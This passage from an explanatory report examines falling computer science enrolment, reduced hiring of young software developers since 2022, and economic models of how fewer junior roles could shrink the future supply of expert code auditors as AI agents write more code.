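The timing of the decline means AI cannot be the whole explanation. The number of computer science majors at Dartmouth College peaked in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At Georgia Tech, the number of new first-year computer science students fell by 35% between 2022 and 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. The decline at four-year colleges steepened in 2026 as agents spread, which is consistent with AI putting students off but also with a worsening job market. Fear of AI probably accounts for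 a real share of the undergraduate decline, but nobody has yet measured how much.

### What students say about AI

In October 2025, the Lumina Foundation and Gallup surveyed 3,801 American college students. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* reported that 47% had thought at least a fair amount about changing their field of study because of AI, and 16% had done so. Among technology students, 70% had considered a change and 25% had made one.

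The 25% figure covers only people who were studying technology when Gallup surveyed them, so it leaves out anyone who had already switched to another field, such as nursing. Some of those it includes may have moved from one computing subject to another, or chosen technology because AI made it more attractive. Gallup did not ask whether AI had made them more or less inclined to study technology.

One student interviewed for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) switched from software engineering to cybersecurity, believing that AI was worse at writing security programs. Another took up physics to work on quantum computers, and a third kept social science as a backup. The student who chose cybersecurity might be better at auditing code as a result.

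AI seems to have mattered less to a small group of high-school pupils. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 80 pupils said whether generative AI had affected their decision to study computing. It had made the subject more appealing to 11% and less appealing to 10%. Each of those figures represents only eight or nine pupils, and the survey predates the steepest part of the decline.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, examined whether students are abandoning all the degrees that AI threatens. They scored each degree's exposure to AI by how many tasks in its graduates' usual jobs AI could do or speed up, then sorted 39 groups of degrees into five bands. Enrolment in the most exposed band was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrolment fell in the last year of that period, but engineering and other exposed subjects more than made up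 for it.

Goldman Sachs economists came to the opposite conclusion, that students were steering away from the careers most threatened by AI. They found that enrolment in computer science and programming had fallen by 10%, while majors leading to jobs with a low risk of displacement by AI and strong recent growth had gained about 3% on average, according to the *Forbes Daily Newsletter* (2026).

Goldman Sachs and Eckhardt and Goldschlag disagree largely about engineering. Goldman Sachs lists it among the fields at low risk, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag put it among the most exposed. Both can be right, since AI can speed up much of an engineer's work without replacing the engineer. If students care about being replaced, a move from computer science to engineering makes sense, and it looks like avoidance of AI on Goldman Sachs's measure but not on Eckhardt and Goldschlag's.

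Eckhardt and Goldschlag's long comparison also includes the boom years before students had reason to worry. When they looked only at the change from 2024 to 2025, degrees more exposed to AI tended to do worse, though the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. This is good evidence against the idea that students are avoiding every subject AI affects, but it does little to show that AI has not put them off programming in particular.

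*Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026) describes a registered experiment that could settle part of the question. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university and randomly assign them to two groups. One group will explore a chart that ranks occupations by their exposure to AI and can ask a chatbot about it. The other will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and talk to a chatbot that gives ordinary career advice. The researchers will use university and employment records to compare the two groups' courses, majors and later jobs.

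The study has no results yet and is due to run until 2036. It will measure only the effect of additional information. Students in both groups have already heard that AI can program, so a small difference between the groups would not prove that knowing this has had little effect.

### Earlier slumps and the cobweb model

Computer science has recovered from two large slumps before. American colleges awarded about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1986 but only about 25,000 a year in the early 1990s, partly because departments with too few teachers restricted admissions. The internet boom brought students back, and the number of degrees reached almost 60,000 in 2004. By then the technology crash of 2000 had driven new students away, and many believed that programming jobs would move to India. The number of degrees fell to about 38,000 in 2009.

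The number of computer science degrees awarded each year took about fifteen years to pass its 1986 peak and eleven to pass its 2004 peak. Growth then accelerated, from about 56,000 degrees in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024. The belief that jobs would move abroad was largely wrong about how many programmers America would need, but the students who stayed away could not be replaced quickly.

The cobweb model is economists' standard explanation for such cycles. They first used it for farm prices, and Richard Freeman applied it to engineers in the 1970s. Students choose a subject based on what new graduates earn today, but they graduate four years later. When pay is high, too many students enter, and they push pay down when they graduate. The low pay then deters new students, which creates a shortage four years later.

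Two equations describe the process. If *E*ₜ is the number of students who enter in year *t* and *w*ₜ is starting pay in that year, then

*E*ₜ = *E*\* + *b*(*w*ₜ − *w*\*)

*w*ₜ₊₄ = *w*\* − *d*(*E*ₜ − *E*\*)

Here *E*\* and *w*\* are the normal levels of entry and pay, *b* is how strongly students respond to pay, and *d* is how strongly pay responds to the number of graduates. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that any gap between actual and normal pay changes sign after four years and is *bd* times as large. The swings die out if *bd* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

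Suppose 100,000 students normally enrol each year and starting pay is normally $80,000. Each $1,000 drop in starting pay deters 2,000 students, and each shortfall of 1,000 graduates raises pay by $300, so *bd* is 0.6. A slump in year 0 cuts starting pay to $70,000 for that year only.

| Year | Starting pay | Students entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | $86,000 | 112,000 |
| 8 | $76,400 | 92,800 |
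| 12 | $82,200 | 104,300 |

The real swings have been longer and less regular, because demand for programmers also changes and not all students are so short-sighted. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite research on engineering students, doctoral students in biomedicine and undergraduates in general, all of which found that enrolment followed the job market in their field.

If today's decline is another cobweb cycle, it should correct itself. Smaller classes would graduate around 2029 or 2030, employers would compete for those graduates, and rising pay would attract new students. Amy Csizmar Dalal, who chairs computer science at Carleton College, told MarketWatch that she expected the field to rebound as it had after the dot-com crash. She also said this year's new students were more enthusiastic than she had expected.

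Expected automation could break that cycle. Students in the cobweb model look only at current pay, while those in the obsolescence model described earlier also consider how long the job will last, so they may stay away even when pay is high. If starting pay for programmers rises and enrolment follows within a year or two, the decline was mainly an ordinary slump. If students still don't return, fear of automation is the more likely cause.

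However, a shortage of expert auditors may not raise starting pay at all. If companies no longer need beginners to write code, the shortage would give them no reason to compete for new graduates, and students would see no sign of it in starting pay.

A shortage of teachers could also slow a recovery in enrolment, as it limited the subject in the 1980s. Departments that hired heavily during the boom now have more instructors than they need, and will be tempted to let some go. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4%, though departments planned to hire more assistant professors the following year. The number of new doctoral students in computer science, some of whom would become professors, fell by 15%. Most of them will not finish until the early 2030s, about when universities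 would need more teachers if undergraduate numbers recovered.

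## Payroll and hiring records of young software workers

American computing departments awarded record numbers of degrees in 2025, but few new graduates can audit difficult code. Most learn this at work, so a company that stops hiring beginners reduces the future supply of experts years sooner than falling enrolment does. The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford researchers published in August 2025 and revised a year later.

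### How the Stanford study classifies jobs

ADP runs the payroll for American companies that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its monthly records from January 2021 to June 2026, keeping only companies that were clients throughout. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Following the same companies prevents the totals from changing whenever ADP gains or loses a client, but it leaves out start-ups. The sample also has few very small firms.

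Each occupation has an AI exposure score, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They had GPT-4 label the tasks that make up an occupation and compared its labels with people's. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It counts half if that would require extra software built around the model:

exposure = share of tasks in the full category + ½ × share of tasks in the half category

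A job with ten equally important tasks, four in each category and two that AI cannot speed up, would score 0.6. The Stanford researchers ranked occupations by score and divided them into five equal groups. Plumbers, cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and information security analysts, some of whom audit code.

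### What the 19% gap means

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. If both groups had started with 1,000 young workers, the result would look like this:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 |
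| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Young people's employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in less exposed jobs such as nursing assistant and stock clerk. The more exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

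Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%. If demand for what these occupations produce had simply fallen, employment of older workers should have fallen too.

The youngest age group is also a good indicator of entry into the field. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had aged out of the group by June 2026, so the study in effect compares two different sets of beginners.

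### Software developers by age

Young developers have fared worse than young workers in jobs exposed to AI generally. In July 2025 the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% below its late-2022 peak, according to ADP Research. The number aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat, and older groups had grown. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which extends the study monthly, still showed a large fall among the youngest developers in October 2026. By then the next-youngest groups had also shrunk modestly, while the number of older developers had grown.

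The decline may be moving up the age range because the smaller groups of beginners hired since 2022 are getting older. Companies may also be hiring fewer people in their late twenties.

A 20% fall matches the drop in entry in the hypothetical country described earlier, which eventually lost a fifth of its experts because entry never recovered. But late 2022 is an unusually high starting point. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) reported in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. Some of the 20% fall is probably a return to normal.

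The government's monthly household survey is too small to check the figures for young developers. It covers about 60,000 households, but in any month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25.

### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

Employment can fall because companies hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when someone appeared on a company's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a departure when someone disappeared from it. They divided each year's totals by the number of workers at the start of that year.

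Hiring and departure rates have fallen for workers of all ages since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce. The employment gap between these jobs opened because companies hired fewer young people into the exposed ones. Layoffs may still have contributed in some places, since a Californian study by Hyman and colleagues found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

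Hiring would also fall if fewer young people applied, but starting pay should then have risen, as it does in the obsolescence model. Starting salaries for young recruits did not rise unusually fast across exposed occupations. Young developers' pay did grow somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, but the gap later narrowed. The researchers suggest that companies may have cut their lowest-paid junior jobs first, which would raise average pay, or that fewer young people wanted the work. The first explanation is more likely because record numbers of computing students were graduating and many could not find jobs. The salary data exclude bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay.

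### Jobs where people hand work over to AI

If AI is responsible, young workers should be hurt most where it replaces their work rather than helps with it. To test this, the researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by purpose. It classifies requests to write a whole document as automation and requests to explain something or check the user's own work as complementary use.

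Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automation in an occupation. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. Complementary use of AI made no clear difference to young workers' employment, but it went with slightly faster growth among people in their forties. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because other causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously produce it.

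In a second test, on tacit knowledge, the researchers had an OpenAI model rate about 7,500 job titles for how much they rely on knowledge from textbooks and from experience. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, and older people's employment grew faster in occupations that rely on experience.

The ratings are a poor guide to auditing, so they don't show that experienced code auditors are safe. The model was instructed to treat programming as textbook knowledge, along with "auditing" and "verifying" information. The ratings therefore miss the judgement that leads a reviewer to suspect that a permission rule has exceptions. The result for young workers also loses statistical significance once the researchers control for education.

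### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Several other things changed at about the same time as AI and could also explain the results. To test these explanations, the researchers compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
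|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Two studies cited in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from a Stanford economics institute, found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two events. The Stanford researchers reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020, mainly reflects industries that make physical goods, and does not vary by age, so it may understate how much low rates had supported junior hiring in software.

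The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains only part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations. By mid-2020, their employment in these occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, compared with 2018–19. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, and that reversal was roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

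Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology companies reduces it by only about a seventh. The researchers also use these results to answer the argument that a 2022 tax change discouraged hiring by stopping companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

Remote work may reduce junior hiring. A company that lets a developer work from home may find it easy to employ one abroad instead, and beginners may learn more slowly away from their colleagues. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work could account for the fall in the junior share of hires in occupations exposed to AI. When the Stanford researchers repeated the analysis with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not. They also found a gap among jobs that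 people cannot do from home, such as bank teller.

These replies are fairly convincing for exposed occupations as a whole, but they do not show that AI caused the fall among programmers. If the gap persists when computer occupations are excluded, something is affecting young accountants and receptionists too. But young programmers may still have lost jobs mainly because technology companies had over-hired, or because programming is easy to send abroad. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the steep decline among young developers has several causes.

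### Where the evidence is weakest

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half, more than any other adjustment in the table. AI-exposed jobs usually require degrees, so the gap might partly reflect a bad period for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their studies. But AI may also be good at what graduates learn in college, and if so, adjusting for education would hide some of its effect. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs.

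The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey the government runs every year. It was 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in ADP's data, so ADP's figures are more credible for software companies than for the whole economy.

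The most demanding test compares young workers within the same company. For each age group, the researchers estimate

log E[*y*(f, q, t)] = *α*(f, q) + *β*(f, t) + *γ*(q, t)

where *y* is the number of workers in company *f*, exposure group *q* and month *t*. The term *α* allows for lasting differences in the kinds of workers a company employs, and *β* for anything that affects the whole company in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. What remains, *γ*, is the change in employment in more exposed jobs relative to the least exposed.

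In the original 2025 version, this method showed a fall of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the same method shows a fall of about 5% in the newer data, which could be due to chance. A less restrictive sample gives a statistically significant fall of about 7%. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth changed less and is about 12%.

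Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method in February 2026 and found that the fall became noticeable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a fall starting then than of one starting in 2022, because the first version of ChatGPT could do little of a programmer's job. The later date also means that most of the earlier fall probably had other causes. The researchers present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

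### Companies that use AI and companies that don't

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) takes a more direct approach, using résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that adopt AI with those that do not. A technology is seniority-biased if it reduces demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Adopting companies also increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

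Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI. This is evidence against AI tools directly replacing beginners, since that should have caused a larger fall where employers promoted the tools.

Neither comparison is conclusive, because companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company already reorganising around senior staff may be more likely to buy AI tools. Expectations could also hide AI's effect on hiring. A manager who expects agents to do junior work soon may stop hiring beginners before buying any, so junior hiring would fall at companies with and without AI.

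AI probably caused part of the fall in junior software hiring since 2024, and the end of the pandemic boom probably caused much of the fall before that. The number of future auditors depends less on the cause than on whether hiring recovers, which is less likely if companies have learned to manage without beginners.

### Unemployed graduates and new vacancies

About 7.1% of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed, according to the Associated Press analysis that Hollingsworth and Forster reported. The rate for all recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, and the national rate was 4.03% in November, according to Berger's (2026) *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

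Part of the problem is that the number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, so unemployment could have risen even if companies had kept hiring as many beginners as before. The unemployment rate also doesn't measure what kind of work the other 92.9% do. It counts a computing graduate who works in a café as employed and leaves out one who has given up looking for work.

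Demand for developers has begun to recover. Indeed job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026, according to SIEPR, though Hollingsworth and Forster reported that there were still far fewer than at the peak. The recovery will add few future auditors if companies fill the new vacancies with experienced people, so the share of vacancies open to beginners would be a better guide to the future supply of auditors than the total number.

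### Learning on the job

Payroll records show a developer's age, job title and salary, but not who reviews their code, and most beginners learn from those reviews. Many graduates now find work at smaller businesses that want help with AI, rather than at large technology companies. Jack Zemke, a Tulane University graduate, told Hollingsworth and Forster that a civil engineering firm hired him as a kind of AI "evangelist". A graduate in such a job may learn a great deal about the business but have no senior programmer to find the mistakes in their code.

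Beginners who join established software teams could be better off than before, because with fewer young developers and more older ones, each beginner has more potential mentors. But those mentors may have less time to teach because they also have more AI-written code to review.

Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane, said companies now want graduates who can start in something like a middle-management role. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, said employers want people who can oversee AI tools without blindly accepting their output, a skill more common among experienced workers. She warned that unless hiring changes, companies will run short of mid-career staff within a few years.

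A graduate who directs AI agents from the first day of work may learn to judge code sooner, or may never learn to judge it well. Payroll data cannot show which happened, because the graduate would appear as an employed software developer either way.

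## Economic models of how juniors become experts

Coding agents have made beginners' code worth less, so companies get less from beginners while training them. Economists have long asked whether companies would pay for training when trainees produce little of value in the meantime, and several have recently modeled how AI affects that decision.

### Why juniors pay for their own training

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained why companies are reluctant to teach skills that other employers can use. If a company spends $100,000 teaching a programmer to find security flaws, a rival that spent nothing on training can hire that programmer away with a higher salary, and the first company loses its investment. Companies will therefore provide such training only if the trainee pays for it. Few beginners have $100,000, and banks are reluctant to lend it because they cannot repossess a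 skill if the borrower stops paying.

Firms usually recover the cost of training juniors from the juniors' work. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the London School of Economics economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm. The firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. It pays the lawyer less than that work brings in, so it recovers the cost of training before the lawyer leaves. Junior programmers' simple code covered the cost of their seniors' corrections in the same way, but AI agents can now write that code.

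There is good evidence that engineers learn from colleagues and that other companies then hire them away. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a large American company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to leave for better jobs elsewhere.

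### When training stays profitable

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain between one senior and one junior. The junior has no savings, cannot make a binding promise to pay later and can leave at any time. A junior who learned everything in the first month could leave in the second, so the senior teaches gradually.

AI affects this bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost for free, so a junior is useful only after learning enough to outperform it. It can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the junior more to learn and the senior more to gain. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects using the expertise leverage ratio:

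*R* = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

An earlier version used a ratio that is easier to picture, the value of a trained person using AI divided by the output of AI alone. If *R* is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. A trained person produces *V* a year, and a junior works unpaid for *T* years to reach that level. (Real juniors earn something, but less than they produce.) Both sides discount future income at a rate *r*. With *s* years of training left, the junior will stay only if their current skill would earn no more elsewhere than

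*V* × *e*⁻ʳˢ

A senior who teaches faster than this loses the junior, and one who teaches more slowly gets less work out of them. If the senior keeps exactly to this pace, the junior's work over the whole training period is worth, in today's money,

*V* × *T* × *e*⁻ʳᵀ

Longer training gives the senior more years of the junior's unpaid work, but the junior has to start at a lower level of skill. The best length for the senior is *T* = 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. The junior then starts with an output of *V*/*e*, where *V* is a trained person's output. If the discount rate is 10% a year, training lasts ten years and the junior starts at 37% of a trained person's output.

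AI disrupts this plan only if it can produce more than *V*/*e*. The senior then has to bring the junior up to AI's level at the start, which leaves less knowledge to trade for the junior's work. Training shrinks to ln(*R*)/*r* years. The table shows one case with *R* above *e* and two with *R* below it, all for a trained person who produces $300,000 a year.

| | AI alone produces $100,000 | AI alone produces $200,000 | AI alone produces $250,000 |
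|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise leverage ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Junior's output at the start | $110,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 4.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Value of the junior's work | $1.10 million | $0.81 million | $0.46 million |

If recruiting a junior and bringing them up to the starting level cost $500,000, the company would train someone in the first two cases but not in the third.

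Training does not necessarily end when the ratio falls below *e*. At a ratio of 2, the junior's work is worth only 6% less than at *e*. Training can become more profitable than before if AI makes trained people much more valuable. If AI raised the trained person's output to $400,000 and could produce $250,000 on its own, the ratio would be only 1.6, but the junior's work would be worth $1.18 million.

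Nobody has measured the ratio for code auditors. In September 2025, Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* described generative AI as mostly good at routine work but not as good as experts at judgement. AI agents have since taken over much more of programming, which lowers the ratio unless the value of human experts has risen as fast.

A company may also undervalue auditors. If nobody notices a flaw that lets customers read one another's invoices, the customers suffer much of the harm. The company counts only its own losses, so it may stop training auditors even though society would still gain from having more.

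### How the same number of jobs can teach less

In Ide's model, AI can weaken training even when every junior still has a job, because fewer juniors work with the best seniors. Suppose a software industry has twelve juniors, and each project needs one senior and four juniors. The three best seniors employ all twelve. AI then takes over one junior's share of each project, so the three best seniors need only nine juniors, and the other three go to the fourth-best senior. All twelve are still employed, but three of them now have a worse teacher and will have less to pass on when they become seniors.

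In the full model people live for two periods, as novices and then as experts, and each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. If *n* is the number of novices per expert, the economy eventually grows each period by a factor of

1 + *g* = *n*ᶿ

where *θ* measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. More novices per expert means that the best methods spread faster.

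In Ide's numerical example, automation reduces *n* from 1.7 to 1.2, and *θ* is 0.5. Growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period of roughly ten years. Output first jumps by 68%, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts can run projects. Compared with an economy that didn't automate, output is 41% higher after ten years and 19% higher after twenty, but slightly lower after thirty, and it keeps falling further behind. The figures are illustrative and depend on there always being some far better expert to learn from. Without that assumption, long-run growth dies out whether or not companies automate.

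Juniors would pay to stay with the best seniors, whose knowledge would raise their earnings for decades. But their wages cannot fall below zero, and they cannot borrow against skills they don't yet have. The best seniors therefore ignore part of the value of the junior jobs they cut. Ide finds that automation can leave society worse off if people care enough about future income.

Larger teams can reverse the result. If AI saves so much supervision that each senior can run two projects with three juniors each, the two best seniors can employ all twelve juniors. This requires AI to be much better than juniors at the tasks it takes over, and supervising the remaining juniors must not delay other work. The evidence from software is discouraging so far, since Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after companies adopted agents.

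Ide also thinks AI is currently displacing juniors more than it is enlarging teams, but nobody has tracked which seniors those juniors end up working for. Reports of graduates going to smaller companies fit the model, although smaller companies do not necessarily have worse programmers.

Automation does no harm in the model if the tasks it removes taught juniors nothing. A junior who no longer has to copy settings between files misses little training. Seniors with fewer juniors may also teach each of them better. Technology can create new junior work too. Spreadsheets replaced clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts complicated formulas to check.

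### Lost practice, lost knowledge and hiring cycles

In Ide's model, juniors learn from the people around them. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people learn from the tasks they do themselves. AI takes over some of those tasks, but experienced managers also use it to create new ones. A company can hire people trained elsewhere, so it has little reason to consider how its choices affect what the industry's workers learn.

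An economy where people can learn a lot at work may settle into one of two stable states. In one, cheaper AI helps skilled managers create more work for beginners, who learn from it and become skilled managers. In the other, cheaper AI takes over the beginners' work, and eventually few people have the skill to create anything new. Afrouzi and colleagues call the extreme case, in which nobody learns at work, a human-capital trap.

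Company profits are about the same in both states, so shareholders would hardly notice which one the economy was in. Beginners earn more in the state where they learn less, so a rise in junior programmers' salaries would be weak evidence that companies were training enough future auditors.

AI could also reduce how much programmers teach people they never meet. A programmer who spends a day on an obscure fault solves her own problem and may post the solution online, where others find it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to make that effort. In the model, each person makes better decisions today, but the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and AI itself depends on that stock. If the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge can disappear altogether. The paper gives the example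 of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, which has become less active as people ask AI instead.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people pass on what they know. This omission matters for auditing because many of today's experts will work alongside younger colleagues for years. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that shared knowledge does not fall to zero if AI can discover useful things by itself. Total collapse is therefore unlikely in programming, but unusual faults would still be harder to learn about if fewer of them were recorded publicly.

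Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, ask how companies' hiring changes over time. The supply of seniors follows a simple rule:

seniors next period = seniors who stay + juniors who qualify and stay

One simulation starts with 41 seniors and 43 juniors, then AI suddenly makes the seniors much more productive. They can now do almost all the work, so the number of juniors falls to about one. In the next period, only 24 seniors remain because almost nobody has qualified to replace those who left, so companies employ 40 juniors to fill the gap. The numbers fluctuate a little longer before settling at around 29 seniors and 30 juniors. People who would have been juniors during the hiring freeze lose their chance to learn, while the next group has plenty of openings.

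This model is more hopeful because a shortage of seniors brings junior hiring back. But it assumes that juniors can do the same tasks as seniors, only more slowly. If agents can do everything a junior can, a company short of auditors gains nothing from hiring beginners this year, and junior hiring may never recover.

The model also shows why a fall in the number of juniors can be harmless. Suppose 5% of seniors and 10% of juniors leave each year, and 5% of the juniors who stay become seniors. The industry then needs about 1.1 juniors for every senior to keep the number of seniors steady. If AI helps juniors learn twice as fast, so that 10% of those who stay qualify each year, it needs only about 0.6, and half as many juniors could produce the same number of experts.

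### How soon fewer entrants would mean fewer experts

The hypothetical country described earlier, with 100 entrants a year and 3,000 experts, gives a sense of when auditors would run short, which none of these models predicts. The table compares the permanent fall in entry discussed there with one lasting only five years.

| Years after entry falls | Experts if entry stays 20% lower | Experts if entry recovers after five years |
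|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 2,800 | 2,900 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,900 |
| 45 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

A five-year dip never reduces the number of experts by more than 100, or about 3%. If the present decline in the United States is an ordinary slump, it will do little lasting damage to auditing. A permanent decline would reduce the number of experts by six times as much, but the full effect would take forty years.

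Growth in the amount of code has an effect much sooner than a fall in entry. If the amount of code doubles, expert time per line halves immediately, even if entry never falls. Training more people would offset this very slowly. If 200 people entered each year instead of 100, there would be no extra experts for ten years, and the total would take forty years to double. Better tools could help much faster. If they let each expert audit twice as much code to the same standard, they would offset the doubling, leaving only the slow loss from lower entry. Without them, a permanent fall in entry and a doubling of code would together leave 40% of the original expert time per line after forty years.

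The losses in the table would be half as large if only half of the people who stay away, rather than all of them, would have become experts. But the losses could also be larger, because many able people leave technical work in mid-career, as Deming and Noray found. If experts worked for twenty years after qualifying rather than thirty, a permanent fall in entry would reduce their number by 10% by year 20 instead of 7%.

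Current productivity figures would not reveal a problem with how juniors are trained. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who developed their judgement before AI existed. In the hypothetical country, half the experts working fifteen years from now are already experts. Companies could therefore train juniors badly for a decade and still see good results from their senior staff.

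### Whether auditing fits the models

Economists disagree about what a junior needs to learn from. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, a graduate who directs coding agents at a small business with no other programmers could learn a good deal, provided that the agents leave her enough to do. In Ide's main model, she learns nothing because there is no expert to learn from. Ide relaxes this assumption in an appendix, where people can also discover things for themselves. The study of engineers who sat near senior colleagues shows that mentors help, but not that they are essential.

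AI might also do the mentoring. It can give a beginner thousands of faulty programs to examine and explain each fault at any hour, and Ide accepts that this could spread tacit knowledge more widely. The result would depend on how the beginner used it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes skill as the product of effort and AI use, so more AI builds more skill in a learner who makes an effort but none in one who hands the work over, however good the AI is. Their finished work can still look the same, much as route suggestions make weaker taxi drivers more productive without improving their knowledge of the city.

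A company can tell learners who practise from those who hand the work to AI by testing them without AI. Announcing the test in advance will lead some who would have handed the work over to practise instead. The test for future auditors could be to find faults planted in an unfamiliar program. This would cost little compared with years of supervised work, but it would not measure knowledge of a particular company's systems.

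A more basic difficulty is that auditing differs somewhat from the skill in the models. Ide assumes that everyone can see how good each expert is, so juniors know whom to learn from. But an auditor who reports no faults may have examined good code or missed a serious flaw, and the company may not find out which for years. This makes good auditors harder to identify and gives juniors less reason to accept low pay to work with them.

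The work that juniors have lost to AI is also mostly writing code, while auditing means judging it. Companies could automate most of the writing without losing future auditors if people can learn to judge code by reviewing what agents write, but the damage could be severe if they first have to write and repair a great deal of code themselves. The models can't be used to determine which is true, because they assume which tasks teach people skills.

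The level of skill juniors need may also rise during their training. Garicano uses the term "supervision threshold" for the level at which a person can supervise AI rather than merely compete with it. One of his examples of work above the threshold is recognising a subtle security flaw in AI-written code. The threshold rises as AI improves, so someone who begins ten years of training today may find that the level they aimed for is no longer high enough.

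### Paying for training

Two Microsoft executives have proposed "preceptorship at scale", in which companies pair junior programmers with seniors. The junior would direct coding agents while the senior explained which results to distrust and why. Juniors would get both practice and a mentor, so the arrangement should work whether Ide or Afrouzi and colleagues are right about how people learn. It would not solve Becker's problem, because seniors would spend expensive hours teaching, and a competitor that trained no juniors could hire them away once they were useful.

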